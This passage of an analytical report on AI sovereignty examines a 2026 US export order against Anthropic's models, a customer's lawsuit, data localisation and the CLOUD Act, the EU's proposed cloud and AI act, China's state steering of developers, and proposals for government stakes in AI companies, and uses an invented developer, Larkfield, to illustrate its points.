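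| All access | Every foreign customer would lose the model. So would Americans, if Larkfield could not tell them apart. | Poorly, because BIS has not treated remote use as an export |

An order against weights might also stop some of the researchers best able to fix a dangerous model from working on it. An order against outputs works only if the developer's filters work. Officials who don't trust the filters can argue that a ban on all access is a necessary precaution. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have had to defend the June order in roughly this way, but the Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention particular outputs.

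Anthropic chose to negotiate, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, had been building Fable 5 into its products, and its developers in Canada lost access. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that no existing export classification covers models in the cloud, TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted and left the court with much less reason to decide whether access is an export.

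### A safety measure or a punishment?

The order came after Amazon researchers reported finding a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic agree on that, but on little else about why Lutnick acted.

The government described the danger as serious and the order as a last resort. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. An official told Axios that the model needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

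Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding, saying the problem was minor and other companies' public models had the same abilities. Critics suspected something worse, because the Pentagon had already blacklisted the company. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

Later events make pure revenge a less likely motive. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI called this a short-term step. Officials were therefore worried about more than one company's models, although they ordered Anthropic but asked OpenAI, perhaps because OpenAI agreed. Even so, the evidence behind the June order was probably weak. According to a New York Times report that Christakis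 cites, some of the officials involved later thought the document that had alarmed them was misleading.

Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was probably a safety intervention that used the wrong legal instrument. The government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, including Americans. When the company refused, officials had no obvious power to order a complete withdrawal. No US agency can recall AI software the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against a dangerous medicine. The Defense Production Act is mainly for making companies produce things, and emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad. Export law was ready to use, but it applies to foreigners. Similarly, in the 1990s the US restricted exports of strong encryption but left Americans free to use it at home.

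Christakis still thinks nationality is a poor test of danger. The order covered a French expert defending a hospital network but not an American criminal.

His explanation is plausible, but it should not reassure foreign users much. If export law is the fastest way to stop a model, a hurried safety intervention will legally apply only to foreigners and will affect Americans only by accident. That happened in June because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. HSF Kramer noticed that the company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect information about citizenship and nationality. With that information, Anthropic could obey the next order by cutting off only foreigners.

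Anthropic objected less to the power than to how Lutnick used it. Only days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published a proposal to let the government block models, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In a statement on 12 June, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that Congress sets in law. A customer in Toronto might prefer Amodei's system to a private letter, but an American authority she has no vote over could still withdraw the model.

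### What allies wanted

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, blamed overreliance on a few models and said it was "never a good idea to have one option". Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. In France, politicians from Jordan Bardella on the far right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left treated the shutdown as a warning about dependence on America. Many Europeans called for more European technology.

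Other allies wanted a say in American decisions. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that "trusted partners and strategic partners" should be part of the process, so that countries could apply similar standards instead of having them imposed. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could build a competitor to Fable 5. He suggested that it secure contracts for access, linking them to investment in data centres and making credible threats over trade.

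A European government could bargain in this way, but the contract would have to bind the US government as well as the developer. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, but lost access anyway. Allied governments also have limited leverage. Anton Leicht, an AI expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought no other country was close enough to the US in chips or data centres to make the Trump administration reconsider. But he expected Chinese open-weight models to become an attractive backup for some uses.

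Some allies got more access after the controls ended. Project Glasswing resumed its planned expansion to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. But Commerce kept its power to withdraw these organisations' access.

### A voluntary review with a threat behind it

The government was due to settle the details of its voluntary review by 1 August. In July, The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026) reported that the talks with developers were also meant to clarify who could have access to advanced models. The White House said it had met the deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it would not disclose what was in the framework or when companies would use it. The White House still had not published the document on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing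 AI models remains hidden*.

A foreign customer therefore can't read the rules that may decide whether it gets the next model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Trump's order does not define which models it covers, and that the scheme could miss risks if important developers decline to take part. Kessler gave developers a reason to take part when he told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

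Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in August, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the White House planned to exempt open-weight models from the review. If the final framework keeps that exemption, a company that publishes its model's weights will face less government involvement than one that keeps control of its model.

Five Democratic senators asked the administration on 3 August for public standards, a way for companies to appeal, and steps to avoid disrupting allied users. Their letter, *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (U.S. Senate, 2026), also calls for a statute. The senators argued that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models, and cited a Chinese laboratory whose share price roughly doubled after the June order. Their general argument is reasonable, though one share price is weak evidence for it.

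Congress was already considering two versions of a Remote Access Security Act, which would treat foreign users very differently. U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), which the House passed in January, would let Commerce regulate any foreign person's access to a controlled item over the internet, whether the user was in Ottawa or Beijing, if the secretary decided that its use could pose a serious security risk. The bill would probably give Lutnick much of the authority that critics thought he lacked in June.

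The Senate version, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), is much narrower. It covers only the governments, companies and people of a short list of countries that includes China, so the Canadian government would have little to fear from it. It applies to rented cloud computing power rather than finished services such as chatbots, and the new power it grants would expire after ten years.

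The existence of the bills is some evidence against the June order. Mayer Brown reads the House bill as a sign that legislators thought the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needed new authority to control remote access. BIS issued a remote-access rule in November, but the agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes a rule about advanced chips and servers, so the rule does not settle whether using a model is an export.

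### What a developer can promise

Suppose a hospital group in Munich wants Larkfield to guarantee five years of service. Larkfield can promise not to withdraw the model for its own commercial or political reasons. It can also promise refunds, help with moving to another supplier, and an older model as a fallback, which would have been useful in June, when Anthropic's other models kept running. It could also promise to challenge a government order in court. But it can't promise to keep serving the hospitals while such an order is in force, and the copy of the weights in Frankfurt changes little as long as an American company controls it.

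Published weights would protect the hospital from such an order, though later versions of the model might still be out of reach.

If Larkfield keeps its weights private, a stronger promise depends on Congress. A law could establish that using a model over the internet is not an export, or limit controls on such use to named countries, as the Senate bill does for cloud infrastructure. It could require public criteria, and notice to customers except in real emergencies. An independent body could hear appeals within days. Without waiting for Congress, BIS could publish the technical thresholds that concern it, as Mayer Brown suggests, so developers would know in advance which models were at risk.

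Larkfield could then tell the hospital when its service might stop and how to contest the decision. That promise would have limits, because a later Congress could change the law and a president might try emergency powers. Congress is also far more likely to protect users in Munich and Toronto than users in Shanghai, so a law that made Larkfield more reliable for America's allies would probably also require it to treat America's rivals differently.

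## Data localisation and foreign governments' demands for control

A developer's promise of service is worth little if its home government can cancel it, so many governments ask for control that doesn't depend on the supplier's word. The oldest of these demands is data localisation, a rule that companies must store or process data inside a given country. For AI the demands now extend to the model itself. In rising order, a host state may ask a developer to:

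1. store customers' data in the country
2. process the data there as well
3. put encryption keys and staff under local control
4. install the model's weights on local machines
5. grant a right to keep the system running if the developer's government orders it to stop

A foreign government might read what customers send to a model, or it might stop the service. A safeguard against one of these risks often doesn't protect against the other.

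### One ministry's document

Suppose an official at the French labour ministry writes a confidential plan to change pensions and asks the ordinary online version of a model from Larkfield, the invented Seattle developer, to summarise it. The plan travels encrypted to Larkfield's server in Oregon, which decrypts it because the model needs readable text. The server then keeps the plan and the summary in a log for 30 days.

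US investigators could get the log with a warrant. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* explains that the CLOUD Act, passed in March 2018, lets American authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction even if the data are abroad. But according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, told a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that a demand for content requires a judge's approval and probable cause to expect evidence of a specific serious crime. A pension plan is unlikely to contain such evidence.

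Intelligence law should worry the ministry more. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let US agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate warrant for each target. Google's representative told the same inquiry that US rules let the company publish the number of such demands only in broad ranges.

An export order could also cut the ministry off from the model within hours, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026.

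If Larkfield stored the log near Paris, French courts and regulators could reach it more easily. American ones could still reach it, because the CLOUD Act applies to data that a company controls, wherever the data are stored. Investigators would serve the warrant in Seattle, and Larkfield would have to retrieve the log. The export order would have the same effect as before.

If the model also runs near Paris, the plan never crosses the Atlantic, so nobody can intercept it on the way. But Larkfield's American engineers can probably still log in to the French servers, and the US government can order them to copy data or shut the servers down.

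Control of the encryption keys matters more for secrecy. If only the ministry holds the key that unscrambles the log, Larkfield can give investigators nothing readable. The plan is still exposed while the model works on it. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by decrypting data only inside a sealed part of the processor, which the cloud company's staff cannot inspect. Microsoft offers customers their own keys free of charge, but its French technology director, Philippe Limantour, could not tell the inquiry what share of customers used any of its encryption options. French staff add some protection because they might refuse or expose an improper order, but they would still work for Larkfield. Neither they nor the keys could overturn an order to stop the service.

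If the ministry ran the model on its own machines with no outside connection, Larkfield would never receive the plan, so a warrant served in Seattle would not produce it. Nobody in America could switch the model off either. Google's representative said nobody could cut off his company's offline product because it already runs without a connection. But Larkfield might need a US licence to send the weights to France, and an export order could block later versions and security fixes. Limantour thought a system without updates would become seriously risky over half-years rather than days. The inquiry also heard that attackers exploit a new flaw within one to five days, but they have fewer ways into a machine with no connection.

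Having the weights doesn't give the ministry permission to use them. If its licence ended when Washington ordered Larkfield to stop, it would have a working model that it could not lawfully run. A continuity right provides a licence that survives such an order, along with the code and documents that a French operator would need. It doesn't provide next year's model. US export rules can also apply to American technology after it leaves the country, so a French operator with American business might hesitate to use the right. Even so, the ministry would have months instead of hours to find a replacement.

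### What Microsoft promised Europe

American cloud companies have faced these demands longer than AI developers have, and they also rent out AI models. On 30 April 2025 Microsoft promised to challenge in court any government's order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and to write this promise into its contracts with European governments. It also promised to keep copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use them if a court forced it to suspend services. A board made up only of European nationals would oversee its European data centres. The company had already promised to compensate customers if it disclosed their data in breach of EU law.

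The promise to sue has some value, since Microsoft sued the US government four times during Barack Obama's presidency alone. But Microsoft promised only to contest an order, not to disobey it. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that analyses the company, added that the promise works only if the US government obeys its courts. Lawsuits are also slow, and the June 2026 export order ended before any court had ruled on it.

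On 10 June 2025, French senators questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, about data from the body that buys for French schools and town halls. They asked him to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without French agreement. "I cannot guarantee that, but, again, it has never happened before," he replied, as Kunert reported for The Register. Carniaux was describing a legal duty that every American provider has, though critics treated his answer as a damaging admission.

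Other executives were less direct. At the 2026 hearing, the inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google whether they would have to hand over French data if they lost every appeal. Microsoft and Amazon described their safeguards and records, while Google said it cooperates with judges in every country where it operates. De Bilbao said Microsoft had never given a foreign authority the data of a French public body, though it had disclosed a private company's data once in three years. Amazon said it had never given the US government data belonging to a company or government outside the US. The inquiry's chairman reasonably doubted that anyone could publish exact counts when some demands are secret.

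### The prosecutor's email

A government can also cut off a single person's access to a service. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). In May, court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Quell, 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*).

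Microsoft denied stopping its services to the International Criminal Court (ICC). In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft (2025) said it had been in contact with the ICC throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both accounts can be true, because the court could have kept its services while one official lost his. It remained unclear who had decided to disconnect him.

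In February 2026 a Microsoft executive, Hugh Milward, told British MPs that the court had made the decision, "not Microsoft". Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that the company later asked Parliament to correct his evidence and apologised for an "inaccuracy". The correction removes Microsoft's clearest denial of responsibility, but it doesn't prove that Microsoft acted alone or against the court's wishes.

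Microsoft's promise to contest orders to suspend "cloud operations in Europe" might not cover one person's account. Google is in a similar position. Its representative confirmed that Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court who is also under US sanctions, could not open a Gmail account even for private use. An AI developer would be subject to the same law if the US government sanctioned the official who wrote the pension plan.

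### The EU's four levels

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the export order against Anthropic, the European Commission proposed a package of laws and plans for "technological sovereignty". Its main measure for AI services is the proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The Act's definition of cloud services includes AI systems that customers use remotely, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). The Commission was worried that three non-EU companies controlled over 70 per cent of Europe's cloud market, while European providers' share had fallen from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022.

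Providers would have to reach one of four levels to serve public bodies. The requirements below come from Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026).

| Level | Main requirements | Could an American-owned company qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customers' data in the EU; no duty to report unexploited software flaws to a foreign government | Probably |
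| 2 | All staff and equipment for the service in the EU; a European security certificate; measures against foreign access to data, sanctions and trade controls | Perhaps, if its measures satisfy the assessors |
| 3 | Owners in the EU, or in an approved country that cannot force providers to disrupt service | Not without restructuring or a change in US law |
| 4 | Owners in the EU, with no exceptions, and effective control of all the software | No |

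Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, conceded that American companies would find the top levels very hard to reach while the CLOUD Act is in force. William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* predicts a limited effect, because the lower two levels stay open to the large American companies and cover most public demand. That may be too optimistic for AI, because a level 2 provider needs measures to avoid exposure to foreign trade controls, and it is hard to see how Larkfield could offer any while it ran the service itself. It might qualify by giving a European operator a copy of the weights and the right to keep using them.

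National governments would decide which public services need which level, so a hospital's model might need level 2 in one country and level 3 in another. A company could still sell to private customers without meeting any level. The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, and would apply only a year after entering into force.

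ICLE's *Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, a brief from a law and economics centre, argues that the top levels require more independence from foreign law and suppliers than is realistic for frontier AI. This is right about the most capable models, since no European company makes one, but many public bodies don't need them. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) points out that other models can do most current work about as well, except for some cyber defence. A ministry could use a weaker European model to summarise its pension plan with little loss of quality, but the difference might matter a great deal to an agency looking for flaws in the electricity grid.

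Governments don't always buy what they say they want. Mark Boost, who runs a British cloud company and so has a commercial interest, says the UK government spends 90 per cent of its cloud budget with large American providers (Chandler (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies*).

### Data rules in China and India

China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure to keep personal and other important data in the country. Its Data Security Law forbids anyone from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without government approval.

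India has been more selective. Since 2018, its central bank has required payment companies to store payment data only in India, largely so that its supervisors can always access the data. The country's 2023 general data protection law allows transfers abroad except to countries the government restricts.

The central bank's reason applies well beyond India. Localisation makes data harder for some foreign governments to get, but usually easier for the host government. That may suit a French ministry, because the host government is its own. But a Chinese dissident who uses a model hosted in a Shanghai data centre has more to fear from Chinese police than from an American warrant.

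### When obeying one state breaks another's law

In 2013 US prosecutors got a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which the company stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over and won on appeal in 2016, because the law then did not cover data stored abroad. The case was before the Supreme Court when Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which settled the question in the government's favour, and prosecutors then got a new warrant.

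The new law left companies with conflicting legal duties. Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data has no force in the EU unless an international agreement supports it, although the regulation may allow the transfer on other grounds. Suppose a US judge orders Larkfield to produce a French official's messages, and no agreement or other ground permits the transfer. European regulators can fine Larkfield up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover if it obeys, and the judge can punish it for contempt if it refuses.

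Microsoft says the 2018 CLOUD Act guarantees its right to object when an American demand for data conflicts with EU law. But the act's procedure for such objections covers only the laws of countries that have a data agreement with the US, such as Britain and Australia. For other countries, a company has to ask the judge to weigh the foreign law under comity, the courtesy that courts show to other states' laws, and the judge may order disclosure anyway.

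Companies therefore try to avoid choosing which state to obey. They ask investigators to get data from the customer instead, and they challenge demands that are too broad. They also design systems so that they have no readable data to hand over, which works because a company only has to disclose data it can access. If all this fails, they obey one state and accept the consequences in the other. Microsoft's offer of compensation seems meant for that situation.

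A more thorough solution is to let a local company run the service. S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, runs Google's cloud technology in France. Google owns 5 per cent of S3NS and has a non-voting observer's seat. Google leaves updates on a quarantined server, and Thales decides whether to install them. Thales says it could keep the service going for 12 months if there were a problem with updates. S3NS gained France's strictest cloud security qualification in December 2025. Bleu, which runs Microsoft's technology and belongs to Orange and Capgemini, was still waiting for the qualification in May 2026. In China, a local company, 21Vianet, has run Microsoft's cloud under a similar arrangement since 2014.

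### More neutral, or bound to more states?

Suppose Larkfield opens local versions in France, India and the United Arab Emirates and runs them all itself. Each host government could then seize Larkfield's local equipment and arrest its local employees, and the US would keep its power over the whole company. Larkfield would be subject to four governments instead of one. Their demands would not offset each other, because the US could close every version and India could close only its own.

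OpenAI's partnerships show that a service can become more local without becoming more neutral. The company has let some business customers store data in Europe since February 2025, and it later added the option to store data in several Asian countries. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, which offers to help governments build data centres in their own countries. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider who owns their digital infrastructure* (2025) notes that OpenAI presented the programme as a democratic alternative to Chinese AI and was running it "in coordination with the US government". A partner country may well get more control over its data, but it also joins a US effort to spread American technology.

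If Larkfield gives a local operator the weights and the right to use them, it can't favour or punish that customer later, whatever Washington wants. But it can't see or stop misuse either, just as Anthropic could not see what Pentagon users typed into Claude. The operator might copy the weights or use the model to watch journalists. Larkfield would therefore want to choose its partners carefully, and its choices could easily follow its home state's alliances.

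To become more neutral in this way, Larkfield would have to offer Vietnam and France the same copy on the same terms. It could do so, but if the weights need an export licence, the US government would decide which of the two countries received them.

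## National champions and state ownership

A government can bring a developer onto its side through orders or by supplying money, chips, customers or protection that the company would struggle to find elsewhere. Private investors may still own a national champion supported this way, but the more the company needs the support, the harder it is for the company to treat that state like any other.

### What the support costs

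| What the state does | What the company gains | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Offers grants, cheap loans or loan guarantees | Data centres it could not otherwise afford | Freedom to move the work abroad |
| Supplies computing power | Chips when they are scarce | Control of its own timetable, since the state can give the capacity to somebody else |
| Buys its services | Steady income | Freedom to refuse a use, once it depends on the contracts |
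| Blocks foreign takeovers | Safety from a hostile buyer | The chance to sell to the highest bidder |
| Buys shares | Capital and a powerful investor | Votes or vetoes, and some foreign customers' trust |
| Limits staff travel or sales abroad | Some protection against poaching and theft | Customers, partners and recruits |

Suppose the US government guarantees a $10 billion loan to Larkfield, the fictional Seattle developer, and lenders therefore cut its interest rate from 9 to 6 per cent. Larkfield saves $300 million a year. The government pays nothing unless Larkfield defaults, but Larkfield has a good reason not to annoy the officials who will decide on its next guarantee.

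OpenAI has shown interest in this kind of help. The Deep Dive's *Sam Altman Denies Federal Guarantees Letter Shows OpenAI Requested* describes an October 2025 letter in which the company proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees to expand data centres and the electricity grid. Ten days later Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. The two statements may not flatly contradict each other, because the letter proposed policies and Altman was writing about his own company. The Trump administration rejected the idea of a federal backstop.

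### How China steers its developers

The Chinese government has far more power over private companies than the US government. The Cairo Review essay on nationalising AI laboratories argues that China therefore has less reason to seize them. It can already influence developers through Communist Party channels, cybersecurity reviews, data rules, government purchasing, partnerships with state-owned companies and the allocation of computing power. The essay calls this "state steering". State-owned companies are building large computing platforms, and China's current five-year plan provides for the government to buy computing services and evaluate models. Developers remain private but come to rely on infrastructure and standards that the state controls.

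Chinese state funds have also bought shares with unusual rights. In 2021 one such fund took 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary and received a seat on its board. A stake that small brings in little money, so the fund presumably bought it to gain influence.

According to the essay, a full takeover would damage the developers that China depends on. These developers need elite engineers, contact with researchers abroad, commercial customers and room to experiment. A nationalised laboratory could have plenty of computing power from the state and still fall behind because its best people had left or because it answered mainly to officials. This argument is plausible while progress depends on engineers' ideas, but it would be less convincing if progress came to depend mostly on computing power, which a state can supply.

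Several things might change the government's mind, according to the essay:

- a developer becomes indispensable and resists guidance on military or security work
- a model causes a serious safety or political incident
- war threatens over Taiwan
- an American laboratory crosses a dangerous capability threshold
- developers move their computing offshore, beyond the state's control

Even then, the essay expects tighter licensing and compulsory government access before any formal seizure.

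#### Registering a model

Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Chinese authorities if they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion. The service must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state.

The technical standard behind the assessment requires a developer to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and draw 1,000 of them at random. At least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a second sample. The second sample includes questions about China's political system, so a developer can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

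These rules give the state some control over what Chinese users can read. They don't cover models used only for research or specify which foreigners a developer should serve. Registration by itself is therefore weak evidence that a company has taken China's side abroad.

#### Travel limits and the Manus order

The evidence about travel limits comes mostly from press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the US. An executive at Bright Data, an Israeli company that collects data from websites, says in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) that researchers at some of his Chinese customers can't leave the country without telling the government. He describes a duty to notify rather than a ban, and he is only one supplier talking about his clients.

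Manus, which makes an AI agent that carries out tasks for users, is the clearest case of Chinese control. Manus and its parent company moved their headquarters from China to Singapore in mid-2025, and in December they agreed to sell themselves to Meta for $2 billion. The Chinese government moved quickly to block the sale. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that officials had barred two of the founders from leaving China during the review, and in April the government ordered the companies to unwind the sale.

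Manus was legally a Singaporean company, but Ang reports that its remaining operations in China were enough for the government to claim jurisdiction. A German lawyer quoted in the article expects any AI start-up founded in China to face the same scrutiny if it tries to sell to an American buyer. Manus had built its agent largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's. If the Chinese government would reverse the sale of such a company, it would be very unlikely to let a foreigner buy DeepSeek, which develops its own models. Chinese founders can lose their best offer when the government blocks foreign takeovers.

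#### Is steering the same as control?

American analysts often treat private Chinese developers as part of the state. Fried quotes a Center for a New American Security analysis that claims the Chinese Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". The Cairo Review disagrees, at least about the military. It finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in their country's military industry, and contrasts them with American laboratories, which work directly with the Pentagon and intelligence agencies.

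Both descriptions may be partly right. The Chinese government probably could get a developer's help if it insisted, but that doesn't show how often it has insisted, and Chinese secrecy makes the lack of evidence hard to interpret. A foreign customer worried about what might happen in a war should give more weight to the government's power, while one who wants to know what a company is doing now should give more weight to the company's record.

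### The American path

Under "soft nationalisation", the state gains authority over how a company develops and releases its models while private investors keep the shares. The Cairo Review predicts that this will happen in the US in three stages.

The government first learns what AI developers are doing, through reporting rules, model tests and information about large computing clusters. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to require developers of powerful models to share safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but leading developers have voluntarily continued to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models.

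The next stage is conditional permission, in which officials influence when a company releases a model and who may use it. Examples include Anthropic's licence requirement in June 2026 and OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-5.6. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, warned Altman not to release the model without approval. Altman later said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). He did not say what the changes were, so foreign customers can't tell whether they concerned only safety.

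At the third stage, operational integration, developers build classified versions of their models and depend on defence contracts. The government gives them priority for chips and electricity and may direct how they use some of their computing capacity.

The stages are useful labels, but companies don't always go through them in order. Anthropic was supplying models for classified work in 2025, a year before the government intervened in its public releases. A company can also be at the third stage in its intelligence work while barely at the first in its consumer business.

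According to the essay, formal seizure would come only after these measures had failed or during a crisis. A takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation, liability and constitutional law. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with artificial superintelligence, but the essay describes this as contingency planning. It predicts that the developers will end up like defence contractors, which are privately owned but hold security clearances and must give the government priority in an emergency.

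Defence contractors are probably the best guide to what soft nationalisation would do to AI developers' neutrality. Lockheed Martin, for example, sells fighter jets to many countries but not to China.

### Public shares in AI companies

On 2 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would require the largest US AI companies to hand over half their stock to a public fund. The fund would give Americans votes, seats on company boards and a share of the profits (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Three days later Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

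In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of its shares. Altman reportedly wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same proportion to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion.

The two plans would affect neutrality differently. Sanders's fund could outvote almost any other shareholder and would answer to the American public. A Brazilian bank that used one of these models would be buying from a company that Americans half owned and partly governed. Altman's plan would give the government less formal power but would still create a conflict of interest. Axios's *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that officials deciding whether to limit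 an OpenAI model would have a financial interest in the outcome. A restriction that cut OpenAI's value by 10 per cent would reduce the value of the public's stake by about $4.3 billion.

If only OpenAI contributed shares, officials would also have a reason to favour it over Anthropic. Equal stakes in every American developer would largely solve that problem, but the government would still have a reason to favour all of them over foreign competitors.

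#### The Intel precedent

The Trump administration held stakes in roughly 20 private companies by June, according to a Cato Institute estimate that Lichtenberg cites. The best known is its 9.9 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel, which it acquired in August 2025 by converting grants into shares at $20.47 each. Intel's share price had risen nearly 400 per cent by July 2026, so supporters could present the deal as a good investment.

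The US government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. But it also got an option to buy another 5 per cent of the company if Intel gave up majority control of its chip factories. Intel's directors may still sell the factories, but the option makes a sale more expensive for the other shareholders. A similar option could discourage an AI developer from moving its research abroad, even if the government never used its votes.

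Intel is an imperfect precedent because the government had grants under an existing law that it could convert into shares. According to Axios, a deal with the AI developers would probably need an act of Congress.

#### Why a developer might offer shares

An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like a political move to win the administration's favour. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suggests that developers may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. News of the offer came six days after the GPT-5.6 delay, which fits both explanations. But Altman had reportedly raised the idea with the administration in early 2025, so the delay can't fully explain the offer.

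David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed public ownership because he thought it would speed up a merger of corporate and government power. He warned that the US could beat China and still end up with Chinese-style social control.

No developer had announced a government stake by early December 2026. Altman said in July that reports about a government stake contained "a lot of inaccuracies", and PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed the idea. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November instead.

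A government might also take over a developer to rescue it. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose that Congress turn the two companies into national laboratories if investors abandon them. Local or regional bodies would run the data centres much like water utilities. The proposal might make the companies more accountable to Americans, but it would give foreigners no vote, and a US government agency could hardly be neutral between states.

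### Champions of smaller states

The French state is one of Mistral's many backers. France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, is a minority shareholder, and President Macron has urged people to use Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML took a stake of about 11 per cent in 2025, and American investors, including Nvidia, also own shares. No government can easily direct Mistral through a shareholding, though France also has influence as a customer and regulator.

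In December 2024 the Canadian government promised up to C$240 million towards computing power for Cohere, a Canadian developer, at a new data centre in Canada. An American company, CoreWeave, runs the data centre, so Canada still depended on a foreign supplier.

South Korea has made developers compete for its support. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to build Korean models and offered them chips and data, planning to drop the weaker teams after regular reviews. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, one of the country's largest internet companies, for using part of a model from China's Alibaba. Barring such reuse was restrictive, because developers everywhere build on open-weight models and Naver's choice might have been sensible in an ordinary product.

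#### G42 chooses a side

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had very strong state support and plenty of money. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of the country's president. For several years, G42 worked with both American and Chinese technology companies.

But G42 wanted advanced American chips, and US officials worried that the technology would reach China. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese equipment. By February 2024 G42's investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings, which had included shares in ByteDance. Two months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. Brad Smith, who had once wanted technology companies to be neutral like Switzerland, joined G42's board.

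In November 2025 the US approved the export to G42 of the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. In return, G42 gave up Chinese suppliers and accepted American security conditions that the US and UAE governments had helped negotiate.

The company had to take a side even though the Emirates, its home state, largely had not and continued to trade with China. It needed chips that only American companies designed and that the US government licensed, and state money could not buy a substitute. A smaller state's champion may be able to stay neutral in its sales or research, but this will be very hard if it depends on one great power for computing.

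### Foreign money

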